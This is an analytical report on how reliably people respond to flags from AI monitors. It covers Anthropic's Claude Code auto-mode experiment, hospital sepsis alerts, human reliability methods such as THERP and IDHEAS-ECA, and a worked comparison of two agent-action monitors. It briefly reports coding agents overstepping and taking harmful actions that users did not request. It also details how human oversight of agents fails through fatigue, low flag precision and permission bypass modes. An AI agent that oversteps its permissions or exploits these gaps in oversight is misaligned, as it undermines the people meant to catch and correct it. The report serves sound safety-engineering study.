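Anthropic chose which results to publish and used them to justify making auto mode the default, a change announced in the same article. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were unusually easy for the classifier or unusually hard for people. This casts more doubt on how far the classifier outperformed the testers than on whether it did. Even if a neutral choice of commands had tripled the testers' rate to 41% and cut the classifier's to 70%, the classifier would still have done much better.

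The testers were not working on their own code, and this could matter more. Someone who realized that a command could only damage a test environment had little reason to reject it. Suppose a share *z* of the testers approved everything for this reason and the others blocked dangerous commands at a rate *r*. Then

(1 − *z*) × *r* = 13.6%

If half of the testers didn't care and blocked nothing, the others blocked 27%. For the others to have blocked 50%, about 73% of the testers would have to have been indifferent. People also know their own projects better, so they would more easily see that a deletion was wrong. But the testers knew that they were under evaluation, which should have made them more careful, and developers at work have deadlines. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for someone guarding their own database, but the real rate would be good only if a large share of the testers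 had been indifferent.

Some of the 143 blocks may also have been luck. Customers reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, for various reasons. If the testers rejected prompts at that rate regardless of danger, only about 11% of them recognized the dangerous command, falling to about 2% after 50 prompts.

The decline during the session is the least secure finding. The article doesn't say whether the number of prompts before the dangerous one was assigned at random. If it wasn't, people who click quickly would have got through more prompts and would be over-represented in the late group. Even if nobody tired, and careful testers always blocked 30% of dangerous commands while hasty ones always blocked 3%, the published rates would still appear if careful testers made up 52% of the early group and 7% of the late one. Sorting that strong seems unlikely to explain the whole decline,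 but some sorting could easily have happened. The late group may also have been small. If it contained 100 testers, the 95% confidence interval around its 5% would run from about 2% to 11%. The 70% fall, from 17% to 5%, is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of fatigue. A repeat of the study could easily prevent the sorting by randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt for each tester.

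Finally, these prompts were routine requests. Claude Code in manual mode asks about ordinary commands whether or not they look suspicious, whereas a monitor selects the cases it flags. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester could reasonably put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 2% or lower. People should respond much more often to flags that are usually correct, as the students at the simulated plant did. But only 0.9% of System A's flags are correct, so they give a reviewer no more reason to expect trouble than these prompts did. For a queue like that, 13.6% may be close, unless the flags also explain what is wrong.

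Auto mode produces something closer to a real flag. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then knows about the blocks. The experiment didn't test how people respond in that situation, which matters most for a design in which AI does the first check.

### How customers use permission prompts

Anthropic reports that customers approve 97% of permission prompts, and says a rate this high suggests many users click through by reflex. An earlier Anthropic engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

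Users may well stop paying close attention to what they approve, but an approval rate is as ambiguous as an override rate, since even a perfect user would approve nearly every prompt if danger is rare. Some of the 3% of prompts that users reject are presumably for commands that are clumsy or unwanted rather than dangerous. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% doesn't show that attention has declined either, because Claude might have proposed fewer unwanted commands or the mix of users might have changed.

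Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because plans come up less often and are easier to read than shell commands. But a plan also gives people much more to object to, such as using the wrong library or doing too much at once, so the rejection rate would be higher for plans even if people read both with equal care. The figure does show that these users don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

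The settings people choose are stronger evidence, because even if danger is rare, a prompt is still needed when it arises. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same because interpreters can run almost any code. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of active users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

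A dangerous command in one of those sessions never reaches a person. If dangerous commands are equally common in every session, and users in the other three-quarters catch 13.6% of them, people catch at most 10.2% overall. Standing rules in the remaining sessions lower this further. An experiment in which every tester sees the prompt doesn't measure this loss, so an estimate for a real workplace needs to include it separately.

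Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Its safety pipeline had marked all of these sessions for review, and an AI model graded how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

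This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. It also covers only sessions that the pipeline marked. If the pipeline marks more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer, the harmful share falls even though nobody is safer. For this to explain the whole gap, about 62% of the marked auto mode sessions would have to be these additional harmless ones. The 6.3% also doesn't measure only human inattention, since a standing rule could have let the harmful action through before the user saw it.

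None of these figures describes a person who reads every command carefully. Anthropic conceded in March that such a person would arguably be worse off switching to the classifier, which missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but it offers no evidence that they would do it well. The advice won't help much if they answer those prompts the same way as the others.

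### Sepsis alerts and the Epic model

For several years, many hospitals have run AI models that scan patients' records and alert staff to likely cases of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals use these models because early antibiotics can save the patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted one from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records.

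In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model alerted on 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The precision was 12%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

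Only 7% of all sepsis patients were missed by clinicians but caught by the model, a figure Healthcare IT News also reports. Since the model caught about a third of all sepsis patients, roughly four in five of its correct alerts concerned patients the staff had already recognized. Timing was also a problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* followed the original version through 2023 in two county emergency departments, where it raised alerts in 7,183 patient encounters. Sepsis was present in 2,253 of them, a precision of 31%. Precision was 7.6% when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Ignoring an alert about a patient already on antibiotics isn't a failure, because the alert is valid but nonactionable.

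Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, and the hospital paused the system, according to EHRIntelligence. At Yale, the Epic model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. This figure comes from the *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* by AgileMD, which sells eCART, the system Yale used afterwards. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as to the model's failings.

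The 13% happens to be close to the 13.6% from the Claude Code experiment, but the testers' figure covers only dangerous commands, whereas Yale's covers all alerts, right and wrong. Like an override rate, Yale's figure doesn't show how many of the correct alerts staff missed.

AgileMD reports that Yale's nurses began the set procedure and completed a screening step for more than 90% of the patients whose eCART scores rose. Because this figure counts patients, it can be much higher than the share of alerts that nurses respond to. If a nurse acknowledges one of a patient's ten alerts, the response rate is 100% by patient and 10% by alert. Yale also tracks whether staff complete the steps, which gives nurses a good reason to fill in the form but doesn't show that they reach the right conclusion.

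### How clinicians answered TREWS

Studies of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), published in 2022, come much closer to giving a response probability. Researchers at Johns Hopkins built TREWS, which flags a patient by showing an icon in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or a pager message. The clinician can open the icon, see why the system flagged the patient, and record whether the patient has sepsis.

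Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and flagged 31,591 of them. A later check of the records against fixed criteria found sepsis in 8,033 of the flagged encounters, a precision of about 25%. The system flagged 82% of all sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed 5,388 of the correct alerts, or 67%.

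Many of those patients were already receiving treatment, so the sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared are more informative. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these 3,775 patients within three hours. In an overlapping group of 2,463 patients with a timely evaluation and a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts and dismissed the other 29% (712 alerts). Multiplying the 80% by the 71% gives a response probability of about 57% within three hours, or a human error probability of about 43%.

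The 43% could be too high, because a clinician who sees the icon may treat the patient without filling in the form. It could also be too low, because the group of 3,775 excludes patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics within 24 hours. The criteria for sepsis will also have been wrong in some cases.

Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert in time if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. They were 22% more likely to evaluate it in time if they had recently used the tool, and emergency department staff were also more likely to do so. Once clinicians had opened an alert, they were more likely to dismiss a true case in the evening or at night. They were also more likely to dismiss one when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, although a model is most useful for patients who don't look septic. Better precision wouldn't necessarily solve this,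 because the difficulty is in judging the individual case.

Sepsis patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than other flagged sepsis patients, after adjustment for differences between them. Part of this difference is probably because obvious cases are quicker to confirm and to treat. Mirugwe also credits TREWS with lower mortality, but the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* lists that evidence among the non-randomized studies. Some of the researchers who analyzed the responses had helped to build the system, and two of them, along with the university, were entitled to a share of its revenue.

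### Newer sepsis results

Epic has since replaced its model with a clearly better one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the new model's precision across four US health systems was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, precision was only 2% to 4%. If the hospital shows staff every high score, they will learn to expect the lower precision.

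The alerts also tend to cluster early in a hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 13.6% of the new model's scores reached the alert threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. An average daily count would therefore understate the load on staff who admit new patients.

Much of the newer research doesn't measure how people respond to AI flags, and a model's accuracy can't show this. Only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, examined what happened to patients as well as diagnostic accuracy. A Korean study of AI warnings about cardiac arrest, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), followed patients' treatment but did not directly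 measure whether staff acknowledged or complied with the alerts. It therefore can't distinguish a model that was wrong from one whose alerts nobody looked at.

Randomized trials can at least show whether alerts changed treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of sepsis patients in a Thai hospital received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alert, compared with 60.1% when they didn't. Without alerts, about 40% of patients waited more than an hour, and the alerts removed about a fifth of those delays. The chance that staff responded to an alert may have been far higher than a fifth, because they would have treated most of the patients promptly anyway. A fifth is the more useful figure for a manager who wants to know what flags achieve, but it is too low as an estimate of how likely someone is to respond to a correct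 flag, since it also includes the cases that the model missed.

Another trial in the same review, of 598 emergency patients, combined a flag on the patient's record with an automatic notification to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The notification meant that a second person could act on each correct flag, but the trial tested the flag and the notification together, so the improvement can't be credited to either one.

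In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026), 60 of the 659 children with an alert at admission (9.1%) had their antibiotics upgraded. This low rate is weak evidence that staff neglected the alerts. Physicians judged that 114 children in the whole study truly had sepsis, so at most 17% of these alerts were correct, and some of those children may already have been on the right drug.

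Surveys can suggest reasons for a poor response that logs don't record. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, asked trainee doctors about an older, rule-based sepsis alert with a linked tool for ordering treatment. Of 80 who knew the alert, 50 complained of excessive alerting and only nine had ever used the tool. But 23 didn't know that they could open it from the alert, and 36 didn't know how to stop the alert from repeating. Only 13.7% of the trainees replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even so, some of what looks like fatigue in a log may come from people not knowing how to use the alert.

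### The settings compared

| Setting | Precision | Volume per reviewer | Measured response | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code experiment | One dangerous prompt per session | 50 or more prompts in longer sessions | 13.6% of dangerous commands blocked | Tester must approve or reject each request |
| Claude Code in ordinary use | – | Dozens or hundreds of prompts a day | 97% of all prompts approved | Same, but users can turn prompts off |
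| Epic model at Yale, 2023 | – (12% at Michigan) | – (about 460 alerts a day across the system) | 13% of all alerts acknowledged | Staff acknowledge alerts |
| eCART at Yale | – | – | Screening completed for over 90% of flagged patients | Set procedure for nurses, with completion tracked |
| TREWS | About 25% | About 14 evaluations per clinician in up to two years | 67% of correct alerts confirmed, about 57% within three hours in the narrower group | Icon in the patient list, no interruption |
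| Sepsis alerts in Qatar | At most 17% | – | Antibiotics upgraded after 9.1% of alerts | Alert at admission |

Only the Claude Code experiment and TREWS measured the response to correct flags, and the clinicians' rate of 67% was about five times the testers' 13.6%. TREWS had higher precision, but that may not explain the gap, because nearly everything else was different too. The clinicians were responsible for real patients, had hours rather than moments to respond, and could see the reasons for each alert. Educators had also visited every hospital to explain the system before it went live. Mirugwe considers the early involvement of clinicians a major reason for TREWS's success, but accepts that the contrast with the Epic model has no single cause.

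The difference in volume is even larger than the difference in precision. The 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS entered an average of about 14 evaluations each over up to two years, or less than one a month for those there throughout. Emergency doctors presumably entered many more, but the average clinician had little chance to become habituated. A tester could see 50 prompts in one session. The 67% is therefore a reasonable starting point for reviewers who get a few well-explained flags a month about cases they are responsible for, but not for a team that clears hundreds of flags a day.

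## What established human reliability methods say about alarms

When nobody has measured how people respond in a particular workplace, engineers can estimate the human error probability from published tables. In most methods, the analyst picks a starting probability for the type of task, then adjusts it for performance-shaping factors such as training. Much of this work began in nuclear plants, where one fault can set off dozens of alarms at once. That may be why the methods handle large numbers of alarms better than alarms that are usually wrong.

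### THERP and the number of competing alarms

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is one of the oldest methods. The final 1983 edition of its handbook, by Swain and Guttmann, includes a table for annunciators, the labelled control-room panels that light up and sound when something goes wrong. The analyst counts the alarms that went off so close together that the operator had to choose among them, then looks up the probability that the operator fails to start a response to any given alarm.

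| Alarms competing for attention | Probability of no response to a given alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11–15 | 10% |
| 16–20 | 15% |
| 21–40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

For up to ten alarms, these figures are based on the assumption that the operator is less likely to respond to each successive alarm. The probability of failing to respond is 0.0001 for the first alarm and 0.001 for the second, then roughly doubles with each further alarm, reaching 0.25 for the tenth. The table gives the average of these probabilities because the analyst doesn't know where in the order the important alarm will fall. For five alarms, the average is (0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.004 + 0.008) / 5, or about 0.3%.

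The handbook gives these figures an uncertainty factor of 10, so the upper bound for ten alarms is 50%. The annunciator table covers only whether the operator starts to respond, which is roughly the first two steps of the four-step chain. Analysts use other tables for whether the response is correct.

The table has no input for precision. It gives 5% for ten alarms whether all ten are true or nine are false, and whether the operator trusts the system or has ignored it for years. The table also assumes that the alarms arrive together, so it doesn't fit a hundred flags spread over a working day, though it arguably fits a hundred that pile up overnight.

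### THERP's formulas for dependence

THERP also has formulas for people who tend to fail together, which matter whenever a second reviewer checks the first. The analyst starts with *N*, the probability that the second person would fail if they worked alone, then chooses one of five levels of dependence and calculates the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed. The last two columns apply the formulas to two reviewers who each miss 30% of correct flags.

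| Dependence | Second person fails, given that the first did | With *N* = 30% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 30% | 9% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 33.5% | 10% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 40% | 12% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30% |

In the earlier example, two reviewers who had learned to dismiss the same noisy rule both missed 21% of correct flags, slightly more than they would under high dependence.

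Dependence makes the greatest difference when each person is very reliable. If two people each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million times. With low dependence, the second person fails at least 5% of the time after the first has failed, so both fail about 51 times in a million. Multiplying several small human error probabilities in a safety case can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

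Analysts choose the level by judgement, based on factors such as whether the two people work in the same team and see the same information. Under more recent NRC guidance on dependency, analysts identify the factors that raise the probability of the second error and report them with the result. This would suit a review queue better, because an analyst could name the noisy rule as the shared cause and a manager could then fix the rule.

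### Multipliers in HEART and SPAR-H

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist J. C. Williams published in the 1980s, starts from a short list of generic tasks. A routine, highly practised task has an error probability of 2%, and a fairly simple one that people do quickly or with little attention has 9%. The analyst then looks through a list of "error-producing conditions", each with a maximum multiplier, and judges what share *a* of the maximum effect is present. For a maximum multiplier *M*, the adjustment is

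(*M* − 1) × *a* + 1

The analyst multiplies the starting probability by the adjustment for each condition. Several of the conditions could apply to flags:

| Error-producing condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Low ratio of signal to noise | 10 |
| Information too easy to suppress or override | 9 |
| Too much information arriving at once | 6 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 |
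| Instruments unreliable enough for people to notice | 1.6 |

HEART's entry for unreliable instruments seems closest to a flag that is usually wrong, but it raises the error probability by at most 60%. An analyst could instead treat the wrong flags as noise and multiply the probability by up to ten. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them can change the estimate by a factor of about six. HEART also covers something close to an override culture, since a dismiss button that is too easy to press and a team that underestimates the danger could together multiply the error probability by 36.

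SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, starts from an error probability of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight factors, most of which multiply these probabilities. For diagnosis, a moderately complex situation doubles the probability and a highly complex one multiplies it by five. A poor display multiplies it by ten and missing or misleading instruments by 50, while poor "work processes", the category that includes safety culture, only double it. No factor directly measures the number of alarms or how often they are wrong, so the analyst has to fit both into categories such as complexity and display quality.

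Boring and Blackman (2007) acknowledged in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that SPAR-H's own documents didn't clearly explain where these multipliers came from. They traced most of them to THERP, so agreement between SPAR-H and THERP about a task is weak evidence that either is right.

### IDHEAS and unreliable information

IDHEAS-ECA, the method that divides an action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, comes closest to what we need. The NRC presents it as its state-of-the-art method for all uses of human reliability analysis. Its tables have separate entries for the number of signals and the reliability of information:

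| Condition | Error probability | Part of the task affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 competing signals | 0.3% | Detection |
| 7–11 competing signals | 1% | Detection |
| 11–20 competing signals | 10% | Detection |
| More than 20 competing signals | 30% | Detection |
| People know the source could be temporarily unreliable | 1% | Understanding and decisionmaking, each |
| Source could be unreliable and people probably recognize this | 5% | Understanding and decisionmaking, each |
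| Key information is highly uncertain | 10% | Understanding and decisionmaking, each |
| Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 30% | Understanding and decisionmaking, each |

The entries for competing signals are close to THERP's, at 0.3% for five signals and 10% for 15. The NRC drew on a large body of earlier human reliability work, so the two sets of figures may share evidence. If so, their agreement is less reassuring. The bands also overlap, so a person with exactly 11 signals fits two rows, one with ten times the error probability of the other.

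The entries for unreliable information are harder to apply to a correct flag. Most describe information that is wrong or doubtful in the current situation, such as a gauge that shows the wrong pressure. A correct flag in a queue of mostly wrong ones gives accurate information about its case, but the reviewer ignores it because earlier flags were wrong. The two rows that mention what people know about the source fit this better, but they give only 1% and 5%. Neither row has a scale for precision, so a source that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 0.9% of the time could both get 5%.

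The method treats unreliable information as having no effect on detection. This fits the expectation that distrust mainly affects whether reviewers open a flag and how they judge it. But the method leaves out the possibility that people who have learned to expect nothing useful from a signal stop looking at it.

The analyst then adjusts the base probabilities with weights for other conditions. Several of these resemble parts of an override culture:

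- If training didn't make clear how urgent and critical key alarms are, the weight on detection is 20.
- If people have no training in seeking confirmation before they dismiss critical data, the weight on understanding and on decisionmaking is 10.
- If nobody checks a colleague's work, the weight on detection is 10, but the weight on understanding and on decisionmaking is only 1.1.

The weight of 1.1 is a placeholder that the NRC used where the literature had qualitative evidence that a condition does harm but no numbers. Other conditions with this weight include staff shortages, poor safety reporting and a hostile work environment. Entering all of them raises the estimated error probability only slightly, which could give the false impression that workplace culture hardly matters. At the other extreme, poor prioritization and scheduling of work has a weight of 50 for understanding and decisionmaking.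 That figure came from three experts, and the NRC tells analysts who use it to document its uncertainty.

IDHEAS-ECA also combines conditions differently from HEART and SPAR-H. It starts at 1 and adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, so weights of 5 and 10 give 1 + 4 + 9, or 14. Multiplying them would give 50. The NRC funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for this part of the method. This matters for flags because the simulated-plant experiments suggest that low precision does much more harm when people are also busy, and simple addition would understate such an interaction.

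### The one-in-ten credit in the process industry

Chemical plants and refineries often use a much simpler figure. In *layer-of-protection analysis*, engineers estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, the operator fails to prevent an overflow after a high-level alarm 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off fails 1% of the time. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

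The operator's failure probability of 0.1 is a convention that applies only under certain conditions. The indication must be clear and reliable, and the action must be simple and well documented. The operator needs training and enough time to act, and the company must be able to audit the arrangement. The alarm must also be independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards. If the failed level sensor also drives the alarm, the operator's response does not count as a safeguard.

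The engineer should therefore give credit for the operator's response only if the alarm is precise enough to be a reliable indication, which rules out an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time. But an engineer may copy the 0.1 from a standard table without checking how often the alarm is false. If operators ignored half of the true alarms, the tank in the example would overflow once in 2,000 years, five times as often as the calculation suggests. The clinicians who used TREWS missed about 43% of correct alerts within three hours, so an AI flag shouldn't get the 0.1 credit by default.

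### Limits on alarm rates

The process industry deals with volume separately, through limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known come from EEMUA 191, a guide by a British association of industrial equipment users. It rates the average number of alarms in normal operation:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191's rating |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
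| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The American standard ISA 18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682 use similar levels. Under both, about 150 alarms a day is likely to be acceptable and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. Before the 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes.

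These limits are design targets, and no formula converts a breach of them into a human error probability. They also depend on most responses being short. If 11 people share System A's 1,009 daily flags, each gets about 92 in an eight-hour day, or one every 5.2 minutes. EEMUA 191 would rate that as manageable, but each check takes five minutes, so the reviewers would spend 96% of the day checking flags. It would be better to limit a review queue by total checking time, which is the number of flags multiplied by the time each one takes.

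System A would also meet this limit with a precision of 0.9%, because the rate of alarms doesn't depend on how many are correct. The standards handle nonactionable alarms separately. ISA 18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, and plants are supposed to review each alarm and remove those that require no action from the operator. A plant that does this properly removes many nonactionable alarms before it measures its alarm rate. An AI developer who adopts only the rate limit leaves out this review, which is the part of the practice that deals with precision.

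### One case through four methods

To see how far the methods differ, suppose 15 flags appear at once and one is correct. The reviewer is trained and has a written procedure, enough time and no other duties. Everyone on the team knows the source is often wrong.

In IDHEAS-ECA, 15 competing signals give a 10% error probability for detection. The closest entry for the unreliable source gives 5% for understanding and another 5% for decisionmaking, and the lowest allowed value for execution is 0.01%. The overall error probability is

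1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9999 = 19%

In SPAR-H, the analyst might adjust only for complexity, rating the diagnosis moderately complex because of the 15 flags. That doubles the 1% error probability for diagnosis, and adding 0.1% for the action gives 2.1%, about a ninth of the IDHEAS-ECA result. Another analyst might also rate the unreliable source as a poor display, which gives about 20%, or as a misleading one, which gives 100%.

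| Method | How the analyst treats the case | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | 11–15 competing alarms | 10% |
| HEART | Routine task, half the effect of too much information, full effect of unreliable instruments | 11% |
| SPAR-H | Moderately complex | 2.1% |
| SPAR-H | Moderately complex, poor display | 20% |
| SPAR-H | Moderately complex, misleading instruments | 100% |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 11–20 competing signals, source that people probably recognize as unreliable | 19% |

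The three SPAR-H results differ more from each other than results from different methods do. The THERP, HEART and IDHEAS-ECA results are within a factor of two of each other, but this is partly luck, because a HEART analyst who treated the wrong flags as noise would get 70%.

The two methods' figures also change differently when the case changes. With five flags instead of 15, THERP's figure falls from 10% to 0.3%, while the IDHEAS-ECA figure falls only to 10%, because it still accounts for the unreliable source. If the source were reliable but 15 flags still appeared, THERP's figure would stay at 10% and the IDHEAS-ECA figure would fall to 10%. A manager deciding whether to spend money on fewer flags or better ones could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the method used.

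Suppose the team has also got used to dismissing flags without looking for confirmation. The nearest entry in IDHEAS-ECA is missing training, which has a weight of 10. It raises the error probabilities for understanding and decisionmaking from 5% to 50% each, and the overall figure from 19% to 78%. In SPAR-H, poor work processes double the diagnosis part, so the lowest of the three results rises from 2.1% to about 4%, an increase of about two percentage points compared with 59 in IDHEAS-ECA.

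### Using these methods for AI flags

The conditions these methods treat as normal are unusual for people who review AI flags. IDHEAS-ECA's default states describe licensed staff using validated procedures to do routine tasks in scenarios they have trained for well. In a control room, engineers have usually decided in advance what each alarm means and what the operator should do. A reviewer who sees that an agent has deleted some files has to work out why, and may have no written rule that settles the question.

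The NRC built IDHEAS-ECA from operational experience and research in nuclear and other fields. For tasks like the reviewer's, it assigns a 1% error probability to detection that relies on ambiguous criteria and subjective judgement, and 10% to ambiguity in assessing the situation. But these figures are generalized from many tasks, and an analyst can't use them to determine how people respond to the thousandth flag from a source that has been wrong 990 times.

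Wrong flags, large numbers and local habits enter the methods in these ways:

| Method | Precision | Number | Habit of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP's annunciator table | No input | Direct count | No input |
| HEART | Indirect, through unreliable instruments or noise | Indirect, through too much information | Indirect, through easy overriding or misjudged risk |
| SPAR-H | Indirect, through the display | Indirect, through complexity | Indirect, through work processes |
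| IDHEAS-ECA | Rough levels of reliability | Direct count, in bands | Indirect, through training and checking |
| One-in-ten credit | Condition for using the figure | Separate limit on alarm rate | Condition on training and audit |

None of these methods takes precision as a percentage. Their defenders can reply that the tables are only a starting point, which a competent analyst adjusts for local conditions. The NRC has published step-by-step SPAR-H guidance for analysts who have information about a specific plant. An experienced analyst who interviewed the reviewers would soon learn that they distrust the flags, and could choose table entries accordingly. The methods also make analysts consider conditions, such as time limits and dependence, that a single measured response rate can hide.

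This defence works if the analyst has local evidence about how people respond. Without that evidence, the analyst can't use the tables or the 0.9% precision figure to decide whether to add 5% or 50%. But if the evidence is good, the analyst may not need much from the tables.

Research that combines AI with human reliability analysis doesn't necessarily fill this gap. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, survey the use of AI to help with the analysis and to detect when operators are tired or overloaded. In that kind of detection, AI monitors people rather than people checking the AI's flags. The same techniques might help to show when a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but Xiao and colleagues name scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement as persistent limits on the field.

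The permission prompts in the Claude Code experiment show how much freedom the analyst has. IDHEAS-ECA gives a 5% error probability for detection when the cues aren't obvious and the person has to search for them. If the analyst assumes the person is also doing a moderately demanding second task, with a weight of 5, the probability rises to 25%. If the analyst also decides that people are rushing and have stopped checking their own work, with a weight of 10, it rises to 70%. Testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. An analyst who knew this could easily justify the choices that give 70%, but one who had only read the job description might have stopped at 5%.

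## Building the estimate: a worked example

Suppose a company has to choose between System A and a stricter monitor, System B. System B catches fewer harmful actions, but it wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless actions, compared with one in a hundred for System A. They could be the same detector set at different thresholds. Each monitors 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and five reviewers share the flags.

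| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags a day | 9 | 8 |
| All flags a day | about 1,009 | about 108 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Flags per reviewer a day | about 202 | about 22 |

If people acted on 90% of correct flags from either system, System A would stop 8.1 harmful actions a day and System B would stop 7.2. A developer who compares detectors by their sensitivity is in effect assuming that people respond to correct flags from each at about the same rate. To find out whether System A would stop more, we have to estimate the response probability separately for each system.

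### The correct action and its deadline

The estimate needs a definition of success that two people would apply the same way. In this example, a reviewer succeeds by stopping the agent and undoing the change within an hour of the flag.

Reviewers can disagree about which actions need a person's review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three different reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so the share that needed a person was 64% by one standard and 30% by the other. These were AI personas and most of the actions were deliberately hard cases, so real colleagues might agree more often. If they don't, the company has to define which actions need a person before anyone counts flags.

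The deadline for a review should depend on the harm the review is meant to prevent. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, bases the deadline on the "reversibility window", the time within which someone can undo an action without the cost growing. In its example, an agent tries to place a purchase order of at least €50,000. The system holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and refuses it if nobody answers.

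If the system refuses flagged actions by default, a harmful order that nobody reviews in time does no damage, so a late response is a business problem rather than a safety failure. With System A, however, about 1,000 harmless actions a day would also have to wait for a person, and the system would refuse every one that nobody reached. This example assumes that actions go ahead while the flag waits, so a response after the hour counts as a failure.

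### Flags per reviewer, with peaks and duplicates

Dividing 1,009 flags by five reviewers gives the average load, but one harmful event can produce several flags. If an agent deletes a folder file by file, nine correct flags might describe only three incidents. Later flags about the same incident probably add much less to the chance of catching it than the first, since the clinicians in Ancker's study overrode most repeats of a reminder they had already overridden. Counting incidents is safer, and the example assumes one flag for each harmful action.

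The reviewers also need enough time to check the flags. At five minutes a check, five reviewers can clear 60 flags an hour. If the agents and the reviewers work the same eight hours, System A sends about 126 flags an hour and the backlog grows by 66 every hour. System B sends about 13.5, which takes up 23% of the reviewers' time.

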